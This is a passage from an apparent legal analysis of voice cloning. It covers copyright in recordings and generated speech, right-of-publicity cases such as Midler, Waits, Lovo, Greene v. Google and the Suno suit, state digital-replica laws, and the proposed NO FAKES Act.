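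Lovo's fair use argument is better. It argued that the recordings had no market for the clones to damage, because the actors had made them for Lovo alone, from Lovo's scripts. The actors answered that the originals and the clones serve the same commercial purpose, and that customers who might have hired the actors now rent the clones. In June 2025, two California judges had found, for different reasons, that AI companies' training on copyrighted material was fair use (Crowell & Moring, *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context*, 2025). A clone seems harder to defend as fair use than a general model because it competes directly with the person it copies. But the relevant harm in fair use is to the market for the copyrighted work, and the actors' loss is mostly in the market for their future services.

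No court has resolved any of this. Oetken had scheduled a hearing on the amended claim for 16 June 2026, but Lovo's bankruptcy stayed the case before then. The stay is the latest event in the case history on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *lerhman v lovo*.

### Who controls the model

If the contract doesn't mention the trained model, the company that has the file controls it in practice. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) describes an AI model as computer code and numerical values called weights. Copyright covers code that people write, but its coverage of weights is less clear because a program calculates them and US copyright requires a human author. A few commenters wanted Congress to create a new right for weights. The uncertainty matters little to a cloning service, which can keep its files secret and rely on trade secret law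 if someone steals them.

The speaker has no automatic claim to a model that sounds like her. Lehrman and Sage accused Lovo of conversion, the civil wrong of taking another person's property, but Judge Oetken dismissed the claim because New York's statute on the commercial use of a person's identity displaces it.

The owner of the recordings may have more leverage, depending on the kind of clone. With an instant clone, the service may still hold the audio sample, which is a copy of part of a recording. An owner who never permitted that copy has a good argument for having it deleted. An embedding or adapter is a file of numbers that contains no sounds, so it is hard to fit under Section 114(b), which gives the owner control over new works that alter the recording's "actual sounds". The owner would probably have to base its case on the copying done during training, as Lehrman and Sage did.

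In most cases, the service's terms determine who owns the recordings, the model and the audio. They usually let the account holder use and delete the clone, but the account holder may never receive the model file.

### Can anyone own generated speech?

The requirement of a human author causes more trouble for the audio. A federal court applied it to AI in 2023, ruling on a picture that the applicant said a computer had made alone, and an appeals court agreed in March 2025. Most generated audio has some human contribution, so it is hard to tell how much of it copyright covers.

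The Copyright Office looks for human expression that people can still perceive in AI-generated output. When an artist fed her own drawing of a masked face and roses into an image generator, the Office registered the resulting picture, but only for the parts of her drawing that remained visible. It does not accept instructions alone as authorship, however detailed, because the program decides how to carry them out. Revising the instructions many times, which the Office compares to "re-rolling" dice, does not change this, and neither does choosing the best of several results.

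In text-to-speech audio, copyright in the script is separate from copyright in the sound. If a person wrote the script, it is a literary work with its own copyright, and anyone who copies the audio also copies the words. The system sets the pitch, pauses and emphasis that a narrator would normally contribute. By the Office's reasoning, copyright probably doesn't protect the sound of narration generated directly from a typed script.

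This matters most when the text is out of copyright. Suppose a publisher has a clone read a Dickens novel and sells the result as an audiobook. A competitor could probably copy the file and sell it too without infringing any copyright. A human narrator's recording of the same novel would have its own protection. If the novel were new, copying either recording would infringe the copyright in the text.

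The report gives some support to a more generous view. Commenters argued that disabled creators depend on AI tools, including text-to-speech, and the Office replied that copyright is available when people use such tools to adapt their own expression. A host who has her clone read a script she wrote could argue that she is doing the same. But it is unclear from the reply whether her copyright would cover anything beyond the words.

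The Office's example of a protected recording is "Where That Came From", a song by the country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, performed the vocal, and a model trained on Travis's old recordings converted it into Travis's voice while keeping Dupré's phrasing, timing and dynamics. The Office registered the recording in 2024 because the software was used as a tool and did not supply the expression.

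A podcaster who wants to own the sound should therefore speak the line, or have a colleague speak it, and convert the performance. Detailed editing might also be enough. Lovo's software let users change a voice's emphasis, pronunciation, cadence and speed, and the Copyright Office accepts, case by case, that control over individual elements can amount to authorship. A few generated corrections do not weaken the copyright in an otherwise human-made episode. A producer who registers the episode must disclose the generated material if there is more than a trivial amount.

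Some services promise that customers will own the output. This promise can stop the service from claiming ownership itself, but it can't create a copyright where the law recognises none.

### What each party holds when the host leaves

If the departing host was an employee, the network owns the recordings and any scripts she wrote as part of her job. It also has the files of the adverts made with her cloned voice, although the advertiser may own the words and perhaps nobody owns the sound.

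A host who leaves a network that owns her recordings can still use her voice. Section 114(b) lets her present a new show in exactly the same manner without infringing the copyright in the old recordings. She can also train a new clone if she makes new recordings for it. If she uploads her old episodes instead, she copies the network's property, and the network could bring the same sort of training claim against her that the actors brought against Lovo.

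Her existing clone is less risky if the network used it for adverts knowing how she made it, since that implies the network permitted the original training. If it is an instant clone, she should replace the stored sample with a new recording, because that permission may have ended with her job.

If a network owns the archive of a speaker's recordings, copyright does not stop it from training a replacement clone of her voice on them. To prevent that, she needs a contract term that forbids it or a law that protects her identity.

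A freelance host who never signed a transfer is much better off. She owns the recordings, alone or with others, and the network has permission to publish them as a podcast. That permission probably doesn't cover building a clone. In the Lovo case, Oetken thought it self-evident that making "test scripts for radio ads" did not include making commercial AI models. But if her producer is a joint owner, he can license the recordings to the network without asking her, as long as he shares the proceeds, so she has good reason to seek a transfer of his share before she leaves.

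The cloning service holds the base model and whatever it made from her recordings. It has no copyright in her voice or in the episodes. It owes its duties mainly to the account holder, which may be the network.

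## When can a speaker stop someone else from copying their voice?

Copyright law allows imitation, so a speaker who wants to stop someone from copying her voice usually has to rely on the right of publicity. The claim is hers even if someone else owns the recordings. Some states base the right on a statute, some on court decisions, and some on both. They also differ on how well known a voice must be to qualify for protection.

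### Midler and Waits

The leading cases arose from adverts. In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam asked Bette Midler's manager whether she would sing "Do You Want to Dance", which she had recorded for her first album, in a Ford television advert. The manager refused. The agency, which had a licence for the song, then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. People who heard the advert told Midler they thought she had sung it.

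Bette Midler sued after Ford's advertising agency hired a singer to imitate her voice in a commercial. She lost at first, but a federal appeals court revived her case in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). The court held that a seller commits a civil wrong in California by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 in damages from the agency.

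California also has a publicity statute, Civil Code section 3344, which lists "voice" among the things a business may not use without consent. Midler won under judge-made law rather than this statute, because the court read "voice" to mean a person's actual voice, and the voice in the advert was Hedwig's.

In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same appeals court explained what a jury has to find. Tom Waits refused on principle to do adverts. Frito-Lay's agency wanted a radio advert for Doritos modelled on his song "Step Right Up", and hired Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had performed Waits's songs for years. Carter's imitation was so close that the agency's producer grew nervous and asked him to tone it down. Nobody liked the toned-down version, and the close imitation went on air.

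The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation: $100,000 for the value of his services, $200,000 for injury to his feelings and $75,000 for damage to his reputation. It added $2 million to punish the defendants, who had known the risk. It also awarded $100,000 under federal law, but the appeals court removed that award as double counting.

The trial judge instructed the jury that a voice was distinctive if its qualities identified it with a particular singer, and widely known if a large number of people across a fairly large area knew it. The defendants wanted him to add that a singer known only to fans of one kind of music does not qualify. He declined, and the appeals court agreed with him. That should help podcasters, whose listeners may be spread across a whole country, with few living near the podcaster.

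The jurors also had to find that people who knew Waits's voice believed he was singing, not just that the advert reminded them of him. This part of the test does not fit synthetic speech well, because a listener may know that software is talking and still believe it has a particular person's voice.

### Actors who are not famous

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, whose voices Lovo cloned from recordings made for other purposes, might well have failed the California test. They sued in New York, where the right of publicity for living people comes only from statute. Section 50 of the state's Civil Rights Law forbids anyone to use a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" for advertising or trade without written consent, whether or not the person is famous, and section 51 allows that person to sue. Oetken let the claims proceed, explaining that a plaintiff must show that such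 a use took place in New York.

The voice has to be recognisable. The actors submitted statements from people in the industry who recognised their voices in the clones, and they quoted Lovo's claim that its voices were "practically indistinguishable" from real ones. Lovo had given the clones invented names, but Oetken wrote that accepting this as a defence would open a "massive" loophole in the statute.

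Oetken rejected Lovo's main argument, which relied on a 2021 amendment that expressly covers digital replicas of dead performers. Lovo argued that the legislature must have meant to leave out the living because it mentioned only the dead. Oetken disagreed because the living already had protection. In 2018 New York's highest court had ruled, in Lindsay Lohan's case against a video game company, that a computer-generated image could count as a "portrait", although Lohan lost because the game character was not recognisable as her. Oetken saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly.

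Oetken also considered whether the suit was filed too late. A plaintiff has one year to sue under section 51, normally counted from first publication, and Lovo had been promoting its clones for longer than that. But a clone keeps producing new speech, and Oetken thought it plausible that this amounted to republication, which restarts the one-year period. Someone who discovers an old clone of her voice may therefore still have time to sue if people are using it.

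The Lovo ruling is the most helpful so far for working narrators, but it does not bind other judges, and the company's bankruptcy has halted the case. Fame will still affect how much a plaintiff can recover, because an advertiser would have paid less for an unknown actor than for Tom Waits.

### David Greene and the NotebookLM host

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a news programme on National Public Radio (NPR), for nearly a decade, and now presents the political podcast *Left, Right & Center*. In September 2024 Google added a feature called Audio Overviews to its research tool, NotebookLM. Users upload documents, and two synthetic hosts, one male and one female, discuss them as if on a podcast. Journalists and users began telling Greene that the male voice sounded like his. A reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, wrote that it "sounded eerily like" Greene's.

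Greene sued Google in a California state court on 23 January 2026. His *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Google trained its software on his broadcasts and deliberately gave the male host his tone, cadence and mannerisms. He brings claims under section 3344 and the judge-made right of publicity, and for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. He acknowledges that Google never named him as the host.

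Google denies copying David Greene's voice. Its spokesperson José Castañeda said the company based NotebookLM's male voice on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

Greene is asking for statutory damages for every podcast that NotebookLM's users have generated with the voice. Section 3344 sets a minimum award of $750, so a million podcasts would come to $750 million. He is unlikely to get a separate award for each podcast, because in 2008 a California appeals court allowed an authenticator of sports memorabilia only one award of $750, although a company had used his name on more than 14,000 certificates. Greene can also claim Google's profits from the voice, which could be far larger, but it would be hard to work out how much of NotebookLM's income came from one voice.

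### What the voice comparison can show

Greene's best-known evidence comes from a company that searches the internet for deepfakes. The company used four speaker-recognition models to compare recordings of Greene with the NotebookLM host, and got cosine similarities of 0.53, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.61. It described these results as "a confidence of 53-60%", on a scale from -100% to 100%, that Google had used Greene's voice to train its model.

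A cosine similarity of 0.60 does not mean there is a 60% chance that the speakers are the same person. To turn the score into a probability, an expert would need to know how often the model gives 0.60 to two recordings of one person and how often to recordings of two different people.

The company also compared the male host with several other NPR presenters. None scored above 0.35, so the software was not just picking up a public radio style of speaking. This is evidence of an unusual resemblance, but a comparison with so few presenters cannot show how rare it is. If only one American man in 10,000 scored as high as Greene did, there would still be about 13,000 such men, and any of them could be Google's actor.

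Also, listeners had already picked Greene out from all the broadcasters they knew, so he was likely to get a high score even if the resemblance was accidental.

The test's threshold is also uncertain. Greene says in the complaint that the company treats anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence of a single speaker. The company's email, attached to the complaint as a blurred scan, appears to put the threshold at 30%. If 30% is correct, the test is weak, because one comparison of two different men, Greene and his former colleague A Martínez, scored 0.34.

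Even a perfect similarity test could not show why two voices sound alike. The company's chief executive was confident that Google had trained its model on Greene's voice, but a talented impressionist, or an actor who happened to sound like Greene, would have produced similar scores. Google's records would be much better evidence. If Google hands over the actor's studio recordings, an expert can check whether the host sounds more like the actor or like Greene, and the casting notes may show why Google chose the actor.

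### Why copyright did not displace the claim

In March 2026 Google moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it. It relied on preemption, the rule that the Copyright Act displaces state claims over the same subject matter and rights. Google argued that Greene's complaint was really about copied recordings, which copyright law governs. Google (2026) also reserved all its other defences in its notice of removal.

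In the federal courts that cover California, copyright law preempts a state claim only if the claim concerns the subject matter of copyright and asserts a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to make copies.

The precedent most favourable to Google was *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006). The singer Debra Laws sued Sony for misuse of her voice after it sampled her recording of "Very Special" in a track by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J, under a licence from the record company. She lost because everything she objected to was in the copyrighted recording. If she had won, performers could have used the right of publicity to block uses that the copyright owner had lawfully licensed.

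In *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California distinguished Greene's case from Laws's. Listeners to the Lopez track heard Laws's own recorded performance. NotebookLM's listeners hear sentences Greene never spoke, and he objects because they sound like him. Breyer described this as the difference between the program's inputs and its outputs. He reasoned that a recording can contain an entire performance but not an entire voice.

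Google objected that *Midler* involved a human imitator. Breyer replied that that decision was about imitating voices in general, and that Greene's claims were the same "but with AI rather than a voice actor". On 23 July 2026 he sent the case back to state court without considering the second requirement or Google's motion to dismiss.

Google's argument had some force, because Greene writes at length in his complaint about stolen recordings and training data. Breyer answered that a plaintiff may choose which claims to bring, even if he could also have sued for copyright infringement. But he warned in a footnote that if Greene meant to argue that the copying itself was unfair competition, copyright law would preempt that part of his claim. Other speakers would be wise to base their publicity claims on how the clone sounds and use evidence about training only to explain how it came to sound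 that way.

Breyer's distinction makes sense for a second reason. Greene's former employers may well own the copyright in his broadcasts. If Google had been right, those employers might have been the only ones able to object to a clone of his voice.

A state court judge then overruled Google's demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. Coats (2026) reported the ruling on 29 October in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. The case can now go forward, but Greene has yet to prove that Google copied him or even that the voice counts as his.

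### When the resemblance is an accident

If Google's account is accurate and the actor it hired just sounds like Greene, Greene would probably lose his main claim. The rule in *Midler* covers deliberate imitation, and Waits's jury had to find that the defendants had imitated him on purpose. Section 3344 applies only to someone who "knowingly" uses a person's voice. Greene alleges in his complaint that Google acted deliberately, but he supports this mostly by citing his own prominence and how closely the voices match. He argues that the resemblance "cannot be coincidental", but it could be, given how many men speak American English.

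A business can be liable even if it uses someone's actual identity by mistake. In a 1983 case that Clint Eastwood brought against the *National Enquirer*, a California appeals court noted that mistake is no defence under the judge-made right of publicity, although it can be under section 3344. In New York, knowledge matters mainly to whether a jury may add punitive damages. A company that bought a clone of Greene's voice from a dishonest supplier could therefore be liable in either state without knowing whose voice it was. An actor who speaks naturally is a different case because he is using his own voice.

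The actor's interests are a reason to require intent. If Greene could stop Google from using any voice similar to his, he could also keep the actor out of work. The more famous a person became, the more strangers with similar voices would need that person's permission to do paid voice work.

But a natural resemblance does not always protect the company that uses it. In 1984 a New York court stopped a Christian Dior advert in which Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked strikingly like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, appeared among real celebrities. Reynolds had agreed to the use of her face, but the judge ruled against Dior because it had chosen her so that people would take her for Onassis. By the same reasoning, if Google told its casting agents to find someone who sounded like David Greene, the actor's consent would not protect the company.

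Records of how a company chose a voice can therefore decide such a case. In 2024 Scarlett Johansson objected to "Sky", a ChatGPT voice that many people thought resembled hers. OpenAI said that it had hired another actress, who recorded Sky in her natural voice, before it approached Johansson. But OpenAI had asked Johansson to lend her voice and she had declined, much as Midler had. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also posted the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson voices an AI. OpenAI withdrew the voice, and no court had to rule on this evidence. Greene's complaint contains no comparable evidence, and he says that Google never approached him.

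A synthetic voice can also resemble someone by accident. A company might generate hundreds of invented voices, ask test listeners to rate them and keep the favourite. Listeners may well prefer a voice because it sounds like a broadcaster they already trust. The company would then be profiting from his familiarity without having imitated him. Under *Midler* he would probably have no claim, at least until someone at the company noticed the resemblance and decided to use it.

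The question is harder once someone has complained. After Greene wrote or sued, Google knew that some people thought the voice sounded like him. That knowledge should matter a great deal if Google built the voice from his recordings, but less if an actor supplied it, because otherwise anyone could gain rights over a stranger's voice by sending a letter.

### The musicians' suit against Suno

A group of musicians is testing how far the right of publicity extends beyond a recognisable voice. On 31 August 2026 the singer Jason Isbell, David Lowery of the band Cracker, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle filed a proposed class action against Suno, whose app generates songs from typed requests. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, the musicians allege that a user who types an artist's name gets a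 song, a written description and a cover image evoking that artist. Their complaint contains no copyright claim.

The musicians suing Suno accuse it of "encoding musicians' identities into its AI model" (Complete Music Update, *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights*, 2026). In their complaint, Isbell, Lowery and colleagues (2026) argue that artists license their identities separately from their music, usually for merchandise they control, and that Suno has taken something with its own price. They rely on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states and the Illinois law on voiceprints.

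In early November Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) summarises Suno's arguments: a prompt is the user's act, the software replaces artists' names with descriptions of a genre, the training data has no field for artists' names, and nobody owns a style. On 24 November the musicians filed an amended complaint, which added 16 acts, including The Chicks. The judge denied Suno's motion the next day "in light of the amended complaint". The denial was procedural, because the amended complaint had replaced the one Suno wanted dismissed, and Suno can make the same arguments against the new one.

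Suno's strongest argument is about style. Singers have always borrowed from each other, and even in *Waits* the jury had to distinguish the singer's voice from his style. If a user asks for Isbell and gets a country rock song in a voice nobody would mistake for his, the voice cases offer him little help. Calle's position is even harder, because he is known for playing the saxophone rather than for his voice. FindLaw calls the plaintiffs' legal theory "ambitious" because it does not depend on a photograph, a direct voice clone or an exact recording.

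The musicians have a stronger claim over the use of their names. Publicity statutes commonly protect a name itself, and Jason Isbell's name identifies him without any comparison of voices. The court would still have to decide whether Suno uses a name for commercial gain when a customer types it and the software replaces it with a description. The answer may depend on how much of the musician's identity remains in the result.

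### Free speech

A right to control one's voice limits what other people may say, so it must be consistent with the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The court in *Midler* distinguished uses that inform or contribute to culture, which the Constitution protects, from those that merely exploit the person. Section 3344 exempts news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns, and Oetken wrote that New York's statute does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest. A journalist can therefore play a clip of a fake recording in a report about it, even if the person whose voice was faked objects.

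The protection also covers drama. In 2018 a California appeals court threw out Olivia de Havilland's claim against the makers of *Feud*, a television series in which another actress played her. The court reasoned that people who portray real events would otherwise have to buy permission from everyone involved, and that the subjects could refuse or demand a kinder portrait. A satirist who clones a politician's voice to mock him would make a similar argument, although a clone realistic enough to fool listeners raises a separate problem of deception.

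Expressive works are not completely immune from lawsuits. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, to sue a television station that broadcast his entire 15-second act on the news. The Court reasoned that people who had seen the act at home had less reason to pay for a ticket. When a work uses a celebrity's likeness, California's highest court asks whether the creator transformed the likeness into something new or simply reproduced it.

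The closest precedent for voice clones may be a 2011 California case about the video game *Band Hero*. The band No Doubt had agreed to appear as computer-generated characters performing their own songs, but players could also make the characters perform other artists' songs. The court rejected the game maker's argument that the game was protected expression, because the characters were exact likenesses of the musicians doing what had made them famous. Using a clone of a podcast host's voice to present a podcast seems much the same, even if every word is new.

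Google has a better free-speech argument than an advertiser would, because NotebookLM's users make programmes about politics, science and their own coursework, and much of that is the kind of speech the Constitution protects most strongly. In his complaint, Greene tries to answer this argument by separating the programmes from the product and objecting to Google's use of his persona to sell subscriptions. This is a sensible reply, since Google could change the voice without changing what its users want to say. It would be much less convincing against an individual user who made a programme about Greene himself.

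Lovo never raised a free-speech defence, so Oetken did not have to test these limits.

### If the network keeps using the host's clone

The podcast host who left her network has one advantage over Greene because nobody could call the clone's resemblance to her an accident. The network knows whose voice it is, and the clone is meant to sound like her.

If a speaker has a claim under New York law and a network uses a clone of her voice in new adverts there, she does not need to be nationally known. The network would have to produce her written consent. A producer's recollection that she was "fine with it" would not be enough under section 50, though it might help in a dispute about their contract.

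In California, a podcast host could argue that even a modest audience makes her voice widely known enough to protect, as Waits's case suggests. She could also try a claim under section 3344. Midler's claim under that section failed because the ad used Hedwig's voice, but a clone made from the host's own recordings is much closer to being her "voice" than another singer's imitation is. Judge Breyer did not decide that point when he sent Greene's case back.

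She would be much less likely to stop the network from repeating her old episodes. They contain her actual performances, which the network owns, so under *Laws*, copyright law would probably preempt a claim that the network was misusing her voice. The network can also hire a replacement who happens to sound like her, but it would risk liability if it asked candidates to imitate her and then let listeners think she had never left.

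## What do the new digital replica laws add?

The right of publicity grew out of disputes over adverts and merchandise, but a voice clone can harm someone even when it isn't used to sell anything. A stranger might use one to publish a free, fake episode of that person's podcast. Tennessee, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that deal with digital replicas directly, and a bill in Congress, the NO FAKES Act, would create a nationwide right.

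### What the older law missed

Much of the argument for a federal law comes from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024). The Office thought protection depended too heavily on where a person lived. Some states protected only people whose identity had commercial value, many covered only commercial uses, and some had no clear protection for a voice. Existing federal law did not fill most of these gaps.

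Hofstra University's *Copyright and AI* quotes the report's examples, which range from generated songs to automated calls that impersonate political candidates. A call in a candidate's cloned voice doesn't advertise a product, so a law about advertising does little to stop it.

The Office recommended a federal law against knowingly distributing, whether or not for profit, an unauthorised replica of anyone, famous or not. People could license the right to replicate them but not sell it, and states could still give more protection. To protect free speech, it preferred a balancing test, in which a judge weighs the circumstances of each use, to a fixed list of exceptions. The NO FAKES Act follows much of this advice but uses a fixed list of exceptions.

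### How four states responded

The state laws differ most in whether they help the living.

| | Tennessee | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024 | AB 1836, since January 2025 | Civil Rights Law section 50-f, since May 2021 | Right of Publicity Act amendments, since January 2025 |
| Who has protection | Everyone, living or dead | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | Performers who lived in New York when they died | Everyone, living or dead |
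| Replica uses covered | Adverts, and any knowing publication without permission | Films, programmes and sound recordings | At first, scripted productions and live music | Knowing distribution of a recording or video |
| Toolmakers | Liable if the tool's main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission | No specific liability | No specific liability | Liable for helping someone they know is breaking the law |
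| Money | Losses and the user's profits | Losses or $10,000, whichever is more | Losses or $2,000, whichever is more, plus profits | Losses and profits, or $1,000 if that is more |
| Exempt | News, comment, satire and similar uses, as far as the First Amendment protects them | News, comment, satire, most documentaries, brief uses | News, comment, satire, biography, brief uses | News, comment, satire, most documentaries, brief uses |

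Tennessee went furthest with its ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security). According to Mondaq, the Act's definition of "voice" includes a simulation that people can readily attribute to a particular person. A Tennessee court therefore could not limit the word to a person's actual voice, as the court in *Midler* did with California's statute.

Manatt's *Tennessee's ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals' Voices* lists three grounds of liability: using a voice for purposes such as advertising, making it available to the public while knowing that the person did not agree, and distributing a tool for producing a particular person's voice. The second matters most for clones, and it covers a free podcast as well as an advert. The third probably doesn't cover a general cloning service, which can copy anyone, but it could cover a website that offers a model of one singer.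 Unauthorised use is also a misdemeanour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The right lasts for ten years after a person dies, and then continues until the heirs leave it unused for two years.

AB 1836 covers replicas of dead people, so living Californians still rely on the state's older publicity law and on AB 2602, which regulates contracts for replicas. New York's section 50-f also concerns the dead. As passed in 2021, it let producers avoid liability for a replica of a dead performer by adding a conspicuous disclaimer, but an amendment signed in December 2025 put the emphasis on consent from heirs or executors. Living New Yorkers rely on sections 50 and 51, as Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage did against Lovo.

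Illinois and Tennessee therefore offer a working narrator the most protection, and neither requires her to prove that she is famous. However, the Illinois minimum award of $1,000 is too small to cover the cost of a lawsuit, and a little-known narrator in Tennessee may struggle to prove large losses.

### The right in the NO FAKES Act

Congress has considered a national digital replica law since 2023. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts the bill introduced on 20 May 2026 (S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House) as the fourth attempt in about three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved S. 4591 on 18 June with a replacement text.

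The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the replacement text proposed by the bill's sponsors, Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn, gives every person a right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A digital replica must be newly created, computer-generated, "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as a particular person. The bill does not cover human impersonators or crude robotic imitations.

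Anyone who makes an unauthorised replica available to the public could be liable, even if they earn no money from it. So could anyone who distributes a product designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals". Training a clone and keeping it private would not break the rule. People and ordinary companies are liable only if they know, or deliberately avoid learning, that the material is an unauthorised replica. Most online platforms can gain that knowledge from a notice sent by the speaker.

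A living person could not transfer the right, even in bankruptcy, but could license it. The licence would need the person's signature and a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, a phrase already in California law, and could last no more than ten years. A licence from someone under 18 would need court approval, could last no more than five years, and would end on their eighteenth birthday. None of these conditions would apply if a union agreement covering digital replicas governed the licence.

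The ten-year limit is weaker than it looks because audio made under a licence can stay in use after the licence ends, on the licence's terms. A company could spend ten years generating adverts and play them for another twenty. The text also doesn't stop the two sides from signing a new licence. The limit does prevent a company from generating new speech for decades under a single licence.

The right lasts ten years after death. Heirs can renew it in five-year steps, up to 70 years, if they show recent authorised use of the voice or likeness. Many performers' families can do this easily, because an old film or recording on sale counts as use.

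Record companies could sue on behalf of artists they have under exclusive contract. The bill defines a "sound recording artist" as anyone who creates or performs in sound recordings for gain or a living, which looks broad enough to include podcasters. A podcast network with an exclusive contract might therefore be able to sue a stranger who cloned its host's voice.

### When a famous voice resembles someone else's

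The committee's amendment limits liability when a replica's resemblance to a person is "purely coincidental" and that person either has no public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value.

David Greene, who is suing Google over NotebookLM's male host, would probably fall outside that limit because he is well known and earns his living by speaking. The bill defines a replica by whether people can identify the voice, and does not mention how the company made it. If the bill had been in force, Greene might have had a claim even if Google's paid actor simply sounds like him. Google could still argue that the voice is identifiable as the actor's, or that it did not know of any resemblance before Greene complained.

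This would be a broader right than the one in Midler, which required deliberate imitation, and it would be worse for the actor. The drafters evidently wanted to protect companies from claims by strangers. An actor who happens to sound like a celebrity has at least as good a case for protection as those companies, but the amendment does not protect him.

### Notice, counter-notice and damages

A speaker who finds an unauthorised clone online would send the platform a notice identifying herself and the material. She would have to state in good faith that the material is an unauthorised replica and that no exception, such as those for news or satire, applies. To keep its protection from liability, the platform would have to remove the material as soon as feasible. Sites built mainly on user uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the work's "digital fingerprint", a code calculated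 from the file. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) has used a similar notice system for copyright since 1998.

The uploader could answer with a counter-notice, but that takes more effort. It must include a handwritten signature witnessed by a notary, the uploader's contact details, an explanation under penalty of perjury and agreement to a US court's jurisdiction. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days or leave it down. If the speaker sues, the platform must remove the material again.

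The minimum damages depend on who is responsible.

| Who published the replica | Minimum damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 for each copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

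A careless platform would reach the $750,000 ceiling after 150 copies or plays. If the speaker's losses and the defendant's profits come to more than the minimum, she can claim those instead, and a court can add punitive damages for deliberate violations. A speaker who wins also recovers her legal fees, but a defendant who wins recovers its fees only if the court decides that the suit was not brought in good faith.

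### What would happen to state law

The bill would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs, with a large exception for claims that state statutes or courts had established by 2 January 2025. The ELVIS Act took effect in July 2024 and the California and Illinois laws on 1 January 2025, so they would survive. New York's amendment of December 2025 came too late for the exception, and its rules for expressive works might not survive in full.

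Companies would therefore still have to follow different rules in different states. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported a complaint from Amy Bos of the technology industry group NetChoice that the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised". She is right about that, although the overlap benefits a speaker in Tennessee.

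### Why the bill has stalled

Coons argues that people should decide how others use their voice and likeness, especially now that software can make them appear to say things they never said. Blackburn says the bill would protect artists and also guard against scams. SAG-AFTRA gathered more than 16,000 signatures in support, and YouTube and TikTok also back the bill. Nobody voted against it in committee, but Roll Call reported that four senators, including Texas Republican Ted Cruz, raised concerns, mostly about free speech.

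The bill went onto the Senate calendar on 24 June, according to BillTrack50 (2026). On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that he asked whether AI images like those President Trump shares, or satire from sites such as The Onion, might break the law. Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz objected again on 17 November.

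Despite his objections, the Senate could still debate the bill and vote on it in the ordinary way, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

### The dispute over free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, signed a joint letter against the bill in June with groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group. The groups fear that platforms will remove lawful material because keeping it is too risky.

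EFF is right that the text gives no protection to platforms' judgments about satire. A platform that has registered a contact for notices and reasonably believes that something is not a digital replica owes only actual damages if it is wrong. This limit covers a platform that mistakes a clone for a genuine recording, but not one that knows it is hosting a clone and wrongly decides that the result is satire. EFF's warning of penalties "up to $750,000 per work" describes the worst case. A platform that generally follows the takedown rules would face a $25,000 minimum.

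The difference is large when many files are involved. *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* (Inserra, 2026), a critique for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an estimate from the industry group CCIA that about 1,300 uploads could cost a service more than $1 billion. At the lower rate, the same uploads would cost $32.5 million. That is still more than enough to make a small podcast host delete a customer's joke before considering whether to keep it, since the host gains almost nothing by defending it.

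The objection about filters is weaker. In *Tell Congress*, written for EFF, Trendacosta (2026) warns that platforms would have to look for "anything that might be a digital replica". The bill requires a much narrower search, for later uploads of a work that someone has already reported, and a fingerprint counts only if a false match is practically impossible. Under a separate clause, platforms otherwise have no duty to monitor, though they may still choose broader filters to save trouble.

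Trendacosta also thinks the penalties for bad-faith notices are too weak to deter a malicious sender. But a sender who knowingly misdescribes the material, or never considers in good faith whether an exception applies, owes at least $25,000, though the victim has to sue to get the money. The same penalty applies to false counter-notices, and it will probably frighten an amateur satirist more than a film studio.

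FIRE's *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression* criticizes the 2025 version with the group's best-known example, a teacher who shows a fourth-grade class a generated video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The 2026 version largely addresses the problem by exempting accredited non-profit schools and their employees for non-commercial work. A commercial history channel that made the same video would have to rely on the act's exceptions.

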